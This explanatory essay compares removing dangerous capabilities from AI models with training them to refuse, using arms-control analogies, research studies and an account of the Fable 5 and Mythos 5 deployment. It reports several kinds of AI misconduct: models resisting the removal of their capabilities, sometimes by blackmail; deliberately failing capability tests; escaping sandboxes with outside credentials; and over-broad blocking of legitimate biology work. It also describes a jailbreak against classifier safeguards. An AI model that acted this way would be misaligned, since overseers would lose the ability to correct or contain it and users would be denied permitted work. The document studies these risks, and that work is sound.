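These advantages are smaller in practice than they look. Audits have repeatedly found supposedly removed knowledge in models that had passed the usual tests of removal. A system might also fail a capability test on purpose, in which case its low score reflects a propensity rather than a lack of capability. Fine-tuning the system on the task makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. For the most capable systems, a valid test often shows that the capability is present, so the claim of incapacity, though easy to check, is false.

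### Missiles and their targets

Military planners have a similar maxim that a country should judge its rivals by their capabilities, not their intentions. A government can secretly change its intentions overnight, but building a missile force takes years and is hard to hide.

Two agreements between Washington and Moscow illustrate the difference. In January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that by the end of May their countries would stop aiming strategic nuclear missiles at each other. The agreement was a sign of better relations, but it removed no capability, because crews could restore the old targets within minutes. Neither country could check where the other's missiles were aimed.

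The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, by contrast, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a class of missiles. By 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 of them, with inspectors from each country watching the other do it. A government that changed its mind would have had to build new missiles. Either country could still have reversed this incapacity by spending enough money, since the treaty let both remove the nuclear devices and guidance equipment before destroying a missile, and their engineers still knew how to make more.

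Retargeting a missile is like fine-tuning away a model's refusals, because both take little time and leave no outward sign. Destroying the missile is more like leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. The comparison is weakest when it comes to inspection. Inspectors can count missiles and watch workers cut them up, but they cannot count the skills in a set of weights. A copy of the weights is also much easier to hide than a missile.

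The maxim is also too strong as a general rule. Britain's nuclear submarines could destroy American cities, yet the United States does not prepare for a British attack, because their long alliance is good evidence of Britain's intentions. Judging by capabilities makes most sense when evidence about intentions is poor and a mistake would be disastrous. Both conditions hold for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, at least until researchers can identify a model's motives more reliably.

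### Proving either property to a rival state

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) imagine that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals through powerful AI. Rivals who feared for their survival might start a war to prevent it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince them that it would not use the advantage to destroy them. The paper uses "restraint" for this government policy, not for a property of a model.

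Private assurances are what economists call cheap talk, since they cost nothing to give whether or not they are sincere. A public promise is worth more if breaking it would be costly. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive government gains V by exploiting its advantage and pays a cost m if it does so after promising not to. It keeps the promise only when

*m ≥ V*

A decisive advantage makes V very large. It may also make m smaller, because a dominant country has less reason to care about its reputation abroad.

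Making a sacrifice in advance does not solve the problem, because an aggressive government would make it too, in order to avoid a war now and exploit its advantage later. Leaders are also replaced or change their aims, which Patell and Guest call type shift, so even a sincere promise may not bind whoever holds power when the government gains its advantage.

Tests of an AI system have similar problems. A patient, badly motivated system would also behave well until it had a decisive opportunity, and retraining can change a model's dispositions after it has passed its tests, much as an election can change a government's.

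Patell and Guest therefore consider removing the option, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could guarantee that its AI systems lack certain capabilities, such as designing radically new weapons. It could instead guarantee a propensity, meaning that the systems would refuse to use those capabilities even if their operators asked.

Patell and Guest think a rival would find either guarantee extremely difficult to verify. The rival would have to confirm that the highly capable systems it knows about have the promised property and that no others exist. Ruling out secret systems could mean tracking large amounts of computing across the United States to find hidden data centres. Promising incapacity instead of restraint wouldn't make that search easier, since a secret system could break either guarantee.

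For the systems a rival knows about, guarantees of refusal and of incapacity have different weaknesses. Anyone with the weights can easily undo refusal training, so the United States would have to show both that a model refuses and that nobody has altered it since the inspection. A guarantee of incapacity is hard to define narrowly enough, because a system that cannot design weapons may still contribute to research that leads to them, and forbidding that research would also block beneficial science. Under either guarantee, a system might help to build a successor that the guarantee does not cover.

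Patell and Guest are more hopeful about partial reassurance. If a rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would use one to destroy it, modest evidence could be enough to keep it from starting a war. They also suggest that narrow limits may be easier to agree on and verify than broad ones. For example, a weapon that must not work in a certain region only needs to detect its location, while one that must never strike first needs to detect whether an attack has already happened.

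### The version that survives

The argument works best for one harm at a time. If a system lacks the skill to cause a particular harm, and restoring that skill would cost more than any likely attacker can spend, its developer does not need to know what the system would do with the skill or what its users want. Restraint does not remove that need, however well testers have checked it. The argument is strongest where the harm requires specialised knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, as with biological weapons. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, which draw on general programming skill.

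Containment supports a more limited claim. It applies only to the operator who maintains the barriers, and only to systems no better at escaping than those used to test the barriers. When a model improves, the operator should stop relying on the claim until new tests support it.

This version of the argument does not imply that an incapable system is always safer than a restrained one. A mistaken claim of incapacity can be especially dangerous, because a developer who believes that a model lacks a capability has little reason to add classifiers or monitoring against it. If the capability is only suppressed, someone who recovers it may face no other safeguard.

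## The argument that restraint is worth more

Many dangerous capabilities are also useful, so removing them gives up benefits that restraint would preserve. Removal also covers only the harms that someone thought to list, whereas a system with good judgement might avoid harms that nobody foresaw. As systems become more capable, there will be fewer harms they cannot cause, and restraint will eventually be the main protection left. People who accept these three premises conclude that developers should build restraint.

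That conclusion depends most on the claim about general ability, because a developer could accept the other two claims and still remove a few especially dangerous skills and rely on restraint for the rest.

### Defenders need the same skills

A programmer has to find a security flaw before fixing it, and often confirms it by writing an input that exploits it. An attacker does the same work up to that point. OpenAI relied on its best cybersecurity models to find the weaknesses in its own barriers. Models that knew nothing about attacks could not have found them.

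Biology has similar overlaps. Reverse genetics is a technique for building a virus from a DNA copy of its genes. O'Brien and colleagues filtered it, among other subjects, out of their training data, but vaccine developers use it to make weakened strains of influenza.

Removing a skill can also damage related ones. Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to limit this damage in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They aimed to keep models from learning medicine while leaving their knowledge of biology intact. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge because their models, which had at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous capabilities. They used a classifier to pick out individual medical tokens and did not train the models to predict them, rather than dropping whole documents. A biology article with one medical sentence could therefore stay in the training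 data.

This filtering method did less damage to biology than dropping documents did, for the same loss of medical skill. The largest filtered models did about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Better filtering can therefore protect neighbouring subjects, but it does not help a doctor who wants to ask about medicine.

The usual reply is that developers can give vetted users who need a dangerous skill a version of the model that has it, and give everyone else a version without it. This weakens the premise considerably, since a skill's value to some users is not a reason to put it in every copy. But vetting will miss some defenders, such as a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program and has no employer to vouch for them. The version with the skill can also cause harm. Its safety depends on its own restraint, its users'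 honesty and the safeguards around it, so limiting access reduces the need for restraint but does not remove it.

### Harms that nobody listed

A filter for virology does not prevent a new kind of fraud. A person of good judgement can often recognise a new fraud as wrong, and advocates of restraint hope an AI system could do the same.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues provide some evidence that good conduct can carry over to new cases. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI systems, then asked the models which of two actions an AI assistant would take in a difficult situation. The bad action always offered some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and could secretly make the new system loyal to the assistant's values.

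About 1% of one model's training text consisted of invented documents about AI systems that behaved well in such situations. This model chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. On separate questions, for which the researchers had written no documents, the rates were 6% and 40%.

A model answering at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the 45% may reflect the lack of a clear preference more than a preference for bad actions. All the questions came from writings on AI safety, so the new cases were fairly similar to the old ones. When Tice and colleagues then gave the well-behaved model standard safety training, its rate of bad choices rose slightly. They suspect this was because the training mostly covered toxic or dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking. If they are right, good judgement about one kind of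 harm may not extend to another.

### Recognising an unfamiliar danger

Judgement also depends on knowledge. An agent that orders laboratory supplies but knows nothing about weapons might not notice when a customer's purchases suggest that the customer is making one. Removing dangerous knowledge could therefore weaken restraint.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea with toxic language, such as insults and slurs. The researchers trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice.

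The models that had seen more 4chan text were better at recognising toxic language, but they also produced more of it. Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic using instructions, fine-tuning and steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. An automated tool scored the toxicity of the resulting text from 0 to 100.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
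|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model that started out more toxic ended up less toxic under every correction. Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model represents each concept as a direction in its activations, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept i as

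*Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i*

where each v is a direction of length 1. A concept with an entanglement of 0 overlaps with no other, and one with an entanglement of 1 shares its direction with another concept. In a very small artificial model, a rare pattern became much less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. A model that has seen little toxic text may therefore have no distinct direction for toxicity, in which case steering against it would disturb unrelated abilities.

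The benefit is less consistent than it looks in the table. Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so a fairer comparison is medium steering of that model against strong steering of the clean one, which left the two about equally good at prediction. In that comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on the prompts used for the table (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on a second set (14.3 against 13.3). With more than 10% 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model. Li and colleagues tested only toxicity, and they say it remains to be studied whether the result extends to other traits.

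Later evidence on medical knowledge suggests the opposite. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the models trained with medical tokens filtered out were better at refusing than the unfiltered ones. One likely reason is that models, like people, can recognise a subject without knowing much about it. In one version of the method, medical words stayed in the training text, but the models were not trained to predict them. Exposure to those words may have been enough for the models to learn what a medical question looks like.

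Tice and colleagues found something closer to the 4chan result. After safety training, a model given extra documents about badly behaved AI systems chose bad actions less often than a model trained on ordinary data. But some other ways of adding such documents left models worse even after safety training, and documents about well-behaved AI systems worked better. With safety training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given documents about well-behaved systems chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

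These studies suggest that exposure to bad conduct can help a model learn to avoid it, but that a model can refuse questions about a technical subject without having learned the subject. They don't cover the case of the laboratory supplies, where each request looks ordinary and only someone who understands the science would see the danger. Researchers could test that case by giving filtered and unfiltered models the same long project with one dangerous step and comparing how often each model detects that step.

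### Whether incapacity runs out

The philosopher William D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024) that hoping to keep AI weak indefinitely is "probably no plan at all", because competition favours more intelligent and autonomous systems. More capable systems may also be able to reconstruct knowledge that developers removed.

Rathi and Radford's results complicate this picture, because filtering became more effective as their models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model did, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model.

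This comparison is relative, but a capability becomes dangerous at a fixed level. The filtered models still got better at medical text as they grew, only more slowly. If developers quadrupled their training compute each year, a constant 7,000-fold handicap would last a little over six years. The handicap might keep growing and last longer, but it measures only what a model learns from its training text, not what a much more capable model could look up or work out for itself.

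Even if incapacity does run out, restraint may not keep pace. More capable systems get more work and more access, and their mistakes can do more damage. Let f be the share of opportunities in which a system causes a certain harm, n the number of opportunities and D the average damage. The expected damage is

*f × n × D*

Suppose a new model has twice as many opportunities to fail as the last one and does twice as much damage each time it fails. Its failure rate has to fall to a quarter of the last model's to keep the expected damage the same. A lower failure rate in tests shows that restraint is keeping pace only if the rate has fallen at least this much.

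Two measurements, repeated for each new generation of models, would help developers choose between restraint and removal. They are the cost of recovering a removed capability, compared with what likely attackers can spend, and the expected damage, f × n × D, with f measured against skilled attackers as well as in ordinary use. Developers should rely mainly on restraint if recovery becomes cheap while expected damage stays level or falls, and should favor removal if expected damage rises while recovery stays expensive.

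The evidence so far is mixed, since GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in some tests of restraint and worse in others. If both measurements got worse, the argument's premise would be true, but the conclusion that restraint is worth more would not follow. Developers would then have reason to contain such systems or not build them.

### Good values and safe behaviour

Anyone who holds a model's weights can easily undo its trained refusals, but this objection is much weaker for a closed model whose weights stay secure.

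D'Alessandro raises a different problem, that a morally aligned AI might be unsafe even if nobody tampered with it. He calls an AI morally aligned only if it can judge almost any action it might take, its judgements largely guide what it does, and its rules have a good claim to be called moral. A safe AI does not unduly harm or endanger people. An abusive chatbot that can talk only to a few unbothered researchers is safe but not morally aligned. An AI that follows a respectable moral theory might be unsafe if, for instance, it would sacrifice many human test subjects for a greater benefit to everyone else.

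D'Alessandro argues that rule-based ethics, which forbids certain acts whatever their benefits, does not guarantee safety either. When ethics and safety conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic, he would put safety first, because people can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction. People might also have good non-moral reasons to survive, such as their own plans for the future, and these would still count if there were no objective moral truths. He also gives some weight to Bernard Williams's view that people owe humanity a loyalty that even a wise and impartial outsider could not override.

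He also doubts that anyone could know an AI's values were right. Its developers would have to be confident that they chose the correct principles, that training instilled them, that the AI can apply them to particular cases, and that it can approximate the answer when it cannot apply them directly. If each of these were 90% likely and independent, the chance that all four held would be 66%.

A defender of restraint can answer that restraint does not require good values, and that developers could train a system directly to avoid a stated harm. But part of the case for restraint was that good judgement would cover harms nobody had listed, and a system trained only to avoid stated harms leaves those uncovered, as a filter does. The more a developer relies on the system's own judgement to cover them, the more D'Alessandro's objection applies.

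A general rule against causing serious harm would not fully solve this problem. Almost every action has some small chance of causing serious harm, so a rule that forbids all such risks would forbid nearly everything. A rule that forbids only risks above some limit provides no way to choose when every option exceeds it.

### Independent and obedient systems

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested whether good character and safety conflict in practice. They asked whether traits that would help an AI flourish, if it can flourish at all, would also make a very powerful one dangerous. They trained models to follow different constitutions, or written lists of principles. A language model drafted answers to prompts, criticised the drafts in light of a constitution and rewrote them. They then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

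The "virtuous" constitution draws on Aristotle's ethics and encourages honesty, justice, self-respect and independent judgement. The "subordinate" constitution draws on Aristotle's notorious account of natural slaves and directs the model to take its aims from human authority. For comparison, Del Pinal and colleagues trained a "helpful-only" model without a constitution.

In the first of two tests of how willing the models were to give up capabilities, each model worked as an assistant at an invented organisation, with certain tools, permissions or computing power. Over as many as ten turns, another model playing someone with apparent authority pressed it to give these up, for reasons that ranged from arbitrary to possibly justified. A judge model scored its resistance from 1 (gave them up readily) to 10 (refused and took steps to keep them). Each model went through ten such scenarios twice.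 Forty more scenarios covered power, oversight, holding to a position and self-preservation.

In the second, the model reads in an office inbox that the organisation plans to remove some of its capabilities. The researchers counted how often it acted against the decision in any way, from asking for reconsideration to blackmail. Other scenarios tested whether the models would authorise harmful acts. The table gives results for models built on Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model.

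| Test | Virtuous | Helpful-only | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to giving up capabilities (1–10) | 5.55 | 4.95 | 4.25 |
| Resistance across all 50 scenarios (1–10) | 5.95 | 4.83 | 3.85 |
| Acted against a planned loss of capabilities | 46.7% | 57.7% | 26.0% |
| Authorised a harmful act | 8.5% | 17.5% | 63.0% |

The obedient model gave up its capabilities most easily but was also by far the most willing to authorise harm. Del Pinal and colleagues see a reason for this in principle: a system that follows orders against its own judgement will also follow bad orders.

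The results support the paper's title less well. The virtuous model resisted more than the helpful-only model in conversation, but less in the office test. With a larger base model, Mistral-Large, the two acted against a loss of capabilities about equally often (50.0% and 52.9%). Training for obedience therefore removed much of the resistance, but training for virtue did not consistently add to it. The scores also don't separate reasonable resistance from unreasonable resistance, so politely asking a manager to reconsider counts as acting against the decision. Some of the resistance came directly from the training examples, one of which taught the virtuous model to decline constant monitoring as a threat to its integrity.

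Even so, the study exposes a difficulty in building restraint. A system should refuse to help with harm and also let people correct it or switch it off, but training that strengthens one of these dispositions may weaken the other. The two are compatible, since a soldier can refuse an unlawful order and still hand over his weapon when told to. None of the constitutions spelled out that combination, so the study does not show whether developers can train for both.

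### Living under a restrained power

Even if developers solved all these problems and built a very powerful system that never harmed anyone, some philosophers would still object, because people would depend on its goodwill.

This objection comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, whose best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit. On his view, being free means nobody has the power to interfere with your choices as they please. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten, but is still unfree because the master could beat them at any time. Pettit calls this condition domination. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to AI in "Friendly AI will still be our master", arguing that people living under a benevolent superintelligence would be in a similar position to pets.

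The complaint is about who has the power to decide, not how likely the system is to cause harm, so it would stand even if that probability were zero. Neither better tests of restraint nor a longer record of good behaviour can resolve it. Del Pinal and colleagues make a similar distinction. They do not predict that virtuous and very capable AI systems would try to harm people, but they say that whether humanity continued to flourish "would not be entirely up to us".

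In Pettit's view, a government does not dominate its citizens if they control how it uses its power, for example through courts and elections. By the same reasoning, a powerful AI would not dominate people who could effectively overrule it, limit its access or switch it off. This favours some kinds of incapacity over others. If an AI ran the economy, making it unable to resist shutdown would do a great deal for people's freedom, while removing its knowledge of virology would do little.

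An AI that people can overrule may still leave most of them dominated by whoever controls it. If a single company could direct a very powerful and obedient system as it liked, everyone else would depend on the company's goodwill rather than the system's. Avoiding domination therefore requires checks on the people who control the system as well as on the system itself.

The objection has little bearing on a chatbot that declines to explain how to make a virus more dangerous, because the chatbot has no power over its users' lives. It matters for systems that could override human decisions on a large scale. How much it should count there depends on how much people value freedom from such power compared with the benefits the system would bring.

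## Which property is worth more in which situation

A developer with limited time and money has to choose between removing a capability and making a system more reliable at not using it. A rough model of misuse helps to compare them:

*expected successes = N × a × f*

Here N is the number of attempts to get the system's help with a particular harm, a is the chance the system can give enough help, and f is the chance its restraint fails. The numbers below are illustrative.

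Suppose a developer runs a model on its own servers and people try to misuse it 10,000 times. If the model's restraint fails in 0.1% of attempts, and the model is able to do the harmful task in half of those, about five attempts succeed. If the developer publishes the weights instead, attackers can remove the restraint, and about 5,000 of the same 10,000 attempts would succeed.

| Case | a | f | Expected successes |
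|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| Hosted, with most of the capability removed | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Hosted, with restraint ten times more reliable | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Published weights | 0.5 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Published, with most of the capability removed | 0.05 | 1 | 500 |
| Published, and half the attackers pay to restore the capability | 0.5 or 0.05 | 1 | 2,750 |

For the hosted model, a tenfold improvement in either property has the same effect, so the developer can choose whichever is cheaper and easier to verify. By the 3/n rule, testers need 30,000 clean trials to show that f is below 0.0001, but only 60 failed attempts to show that a is below 0.05. However, the 60 attempts must be as good as any an attacker could make, which may take more work than running the 30,000 trials.

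When weights are published, better restraint doesn't help against these attackers, and the value of removing the capability depends on how many of them have the resources to reverse it. If a tenth of them restore the capability, the model gives 950 successes instead of 2,750.

The model counts successes but does not weight them by the damage each one does. Half an expected success might be acceptable for petty fraud but not for an engineered pandemic. The model also leaves out what attackers could do with other tools, so it overstates the harm a system adds when an equally capable one is already available.

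### When one attacker can defeat both protections

Multiplying a by f assumes that attempts that get past restraint are no more likely than others to overcome a missing capability, but skilled attackers may be good at both.

Suppose 9,990 of the 10,000 attempts come from amateurs who never defeat the hosted model's restraint, and ten come from experts who always do. The average f is still 0.001. The developer now removes most of the capability, which lowers a to 0.05 for the amateurs. The experts put the missing material into their prompts, so a stays at 0.5 for them. The number of successes is then 10 × 0.5 × 1 = 5, the same as before the removal, whereas multiplying the averages gives about 0.5.

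In general, with ā and f̄ as the averages over all attempts,

*expected successes = N × (ā × f̄ + cov(a, f))*

The covariance, cov(a, f), is positive when a and f tend to be high in the same attempts. In this example it accounts for about 4.5 of the five successes. A developer can avoid the mistake by estimating a and f separately for each kind of attacker and adding up the results. The developer can also have one team attack both protections together, since separate teams would miss this overlap.

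### A model that its developer hosts

Restraint is usually worth more than incapacity in a hosted model, because the developer can protect it from tampering, and removing a skill would also take it away from legitimate users, which can be a large loss. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to find flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

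Testers can attack a hosted model's restraint before release, and the developer can then monitor real use and correct failures. Corrections need to be fast because f can rise suddenly. Suppose someone publishes a prompt that defeats the model's refusals half the time, and people make 200 attempts with it before the developer blocks it. If a is 0.5, then 50 of those attempts succeed, ten times as many as the developer expected from all 10,000 attempts.

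Anthropic combined several protections when it released one model under two names on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Safety classifiers check whether requests to Fable involve cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers it instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

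This design uses both properties. Fable's training gives it some restraint, the classifiers limit access to its most dangerous skills, and the weaker model is less able to help an attacker. If the classifiers catch a share c of harmful attempts, and both models have the same f,

*expected successes = N × f × [(1 − c) × a(strong) + c × a(weak)]*

Suppose c is 0.99, f is 0.001, and a is 0.5 for the strong model and 0.05 for the weak one. Of 10,000 attempts, about 0.55 would succeed on average, compared with five without the classifiers and 0.05 if the product refused every flagged request. About nine tenths of the remaining risk comes from the weak model, so a better classifier would hardly reduce it. To do that, the developer would have to improve the weak model's restraint or replace it with a less capable one. This approach is riskier than refusing every flagged request, but a harmless user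 whose request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer.

The best substitute model can differ by subject. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for a later version, flagged cybersecurity requests normally go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic both deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training and sends that model's flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

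Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. In another organisation's test, Fable did not comply with any harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic does not expect to prevent every universal jailbreak, but it wants them to be slow and expensive enough to develop that it can detect them before attackers use them widely. It keeps records of Fable's use for 30 days partly for this purpose.

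Users also need to know which model answered them. Two days after the launch, Anthropic promised to tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). These notices make it easier for attackers to find out what the classifiers allow, but without them, a scientist could mistake the weaker model's answer for the best Fable can do.

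### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

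The government's letter cited national security authorities but did not explain the specific concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

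Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. In its view, the method gave access only to routine defensive work that the classifiers blocked as a precaution. This account comes from a company that wanted the order lifted, and the government's reasoning may have been different.

In terms of the model above, the researchers had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail, while Anthropic argued that the failure gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. If Anthropic was right, the method added very little risk. But it might still have led to a more serious method, and officials could not easily rule that out within days of the launch.

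Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Their draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it.

A high score on the last two would be a warning that N and f could rise quickly.

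The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July. Mythos returned at first only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

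### What the safeguards cost biologists

At launch, most biology and chemistry requests to Fable went to the weaker model, so Fable was much less useful in biology than the average of 5% of sessions suggests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that harmful and beneficial work can look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Anthropic chose a very broad classifier because it expected that developing a more precise one first would delay Fable's release by weeks or months.

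On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a revised classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. The change mainly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and health professionals doing clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the 85% more narrowly, as the drop in how often the classifier flagged harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

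The scientists who might gain most from a more capable model therefore gained little from the revision. Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models in a programme offering scientists cheaper access to its models.

Fable 5.2, released in November, cut biology blocks by about a further 40% and cybersecurity blocks by about 60% compared with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. Customers can see whether Fable blocks fewer of their harmless requests, but they have no comparable way to tell whether more harmful ones get through.

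Outside the restricted subjects, the safeguards seem to reduce Fable's usefulness very little. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, and it attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

### Giving different users different capabilities

Trusted-access programmes let a developer offer a dangerous skill only to people who need it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels of access for security professionals, and a similar programme serves life scientists. OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that such programmes give AI companies a say in which defenders can use the best tools.

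Vetting has to be very accurate, because an attacker who passes it faces fewer safeguards. Suppose 100 of 10,000 harmful attempts come from vetted accounts, where a and f are both 0.5, and the other 9,900 come from the public, where a is 0.05 and f is 0.001. The vetted accounts would produce 25 successes and the public about 0.5. The developer would have to cut harmful attempts from vetted accounts to about two for them to produce no more successes than the public. Monitoring can help, since a vetted user has given the developer a name and has more to lose from being caught.

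A developer can also offer a skill through a tool with a limited purpose. Anthropic's corporate customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks repairs, even if they have not joined the verification programme. They get much of the defensive benefit but have less freedom to direct the model, though an attacker might be able to have the tool scan someone else's code.

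Such restrictions give defenders time to repair their software, but they will protect people less once attackers can get similar capabilities elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* reports that, at the time of the expansion, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. Anthropic warned that those companies might release the models without safeguards.

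Removable modules would let a developer control what the model knows as well as who can reach it. A user who gets a request past Fable's classifiers reaches a model with all its skills. GRAM is a training method that confines selected subjects to modules the developer can switch off, so a user without access to the virology module would reach a model that knows much less virology. The model would keep its full ability in other subjects, whereas handing a request to a weaker model lowers the quality of the whole answer.

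Modules are less flexible than classifiers, however. A developer can revise a classifier in weeks, as Anthropic did, but has to decide which subjects to separate into modules before training the model.

### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can delete its dangerous modules first, but cannot make anyone use a classifier. Protection against deliberate misuse therefore depends almost entirely on incapacity. Before release, the best available check is to fine-tune the model the way a determined attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to estimate how hard it would be for each kind of attacker to restore the deleted capabilities.

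Small reductions do not help much. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's benchmark fell by about a tenth after filtering. If *a* fell by the same proportion in the example of published weights, the number of successes would fall only from 5,000 to about 4,500.

Restraint still has some value in a published model. Many people run such models unaltered, and trained refusals may stop those who act on impulse or don't know how to remove the refusals. If a fifth of the 10,000 attempts came from such people and the refusals stopped nearly all of those attempts, about 4,000 attempts would succeed instead of 5,000. Restraint may also keep a company's own agents from causing harm by mistake. Neither benefit would justify publishing a model that could help with a catastrophe.

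Sometimes a developer cannot remove a dangerous capability without ruining the model. This may be true of advanced cyberattack skills in a programming model. Restraint cannot make such a model safe once its weights are public. If other published models do not already offer the same capability, the safest choice is to keep the weights private.

### Stolen weights

Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so anyone who stole the weights of either would have the abilities of both, without the classifiers. Handing requests to a weaker model protects against misuse only while the developer controls the service.

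If t is the chance of theft, the expected number of successes from stolen weights is roughly

*t × N × a*

with f again set to 1. Suppose t is 5%, and the thieves would make 100 attempts with a at 0.5. The expected number of successes is 2.5, half as many as for the hosted model. A group able to steal a leading developer's weights can probably also restore a removed capability, so removal might lower a only to 0.4 and the result to 2. Halving the chance of theft would lower it to 1.25.

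Security is therefore the main protection. It prevents harm by denying attackers access, without any change to the model's skills or restraint. Removing a capability becomes more valuable if the thieves are likely to share the weights with less skilled people without restoring the capability first. A developer that used removable modules could also keep the dangerous ones on separate, better protected servers, so that someone who stole the public version would not get them.

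To verify security, the developer can hire experts to try to break in and can check who has access to the weights. These tests may find weaknesses but cannot show that none remain. The absence of a known theft is only modest evidence of security, because a careful thief might leave no obvious trace. Testers can estimate how hard it would be to restore a removed capability the same way they would for published weights, but they should assume a richer and more skilled attacker.

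### A developer's own research agents

When a company uses AI agents for its own research, the main danger is that an agent will cause harm nobody asked for. Here, N is the number of tasks in which a forbidden action would help the agent, a is the chance that the agent can take that action, and f is the chance that it does so when it can.

The company can rarely lower *a* by removing skills, because it wants agents that can write software, find flaws and solve unfamiliar problems. It can limit their access instead, but research often requires some access to data, tools and other computers. The company therefore has to rely on both containment and restraint, with monitoring to catch failures of either, as in OpenAI's layers of protection.

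Anthropic tested restraint in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Because the sandbox was easy to escape, these rates estimate f more closely than a × f.

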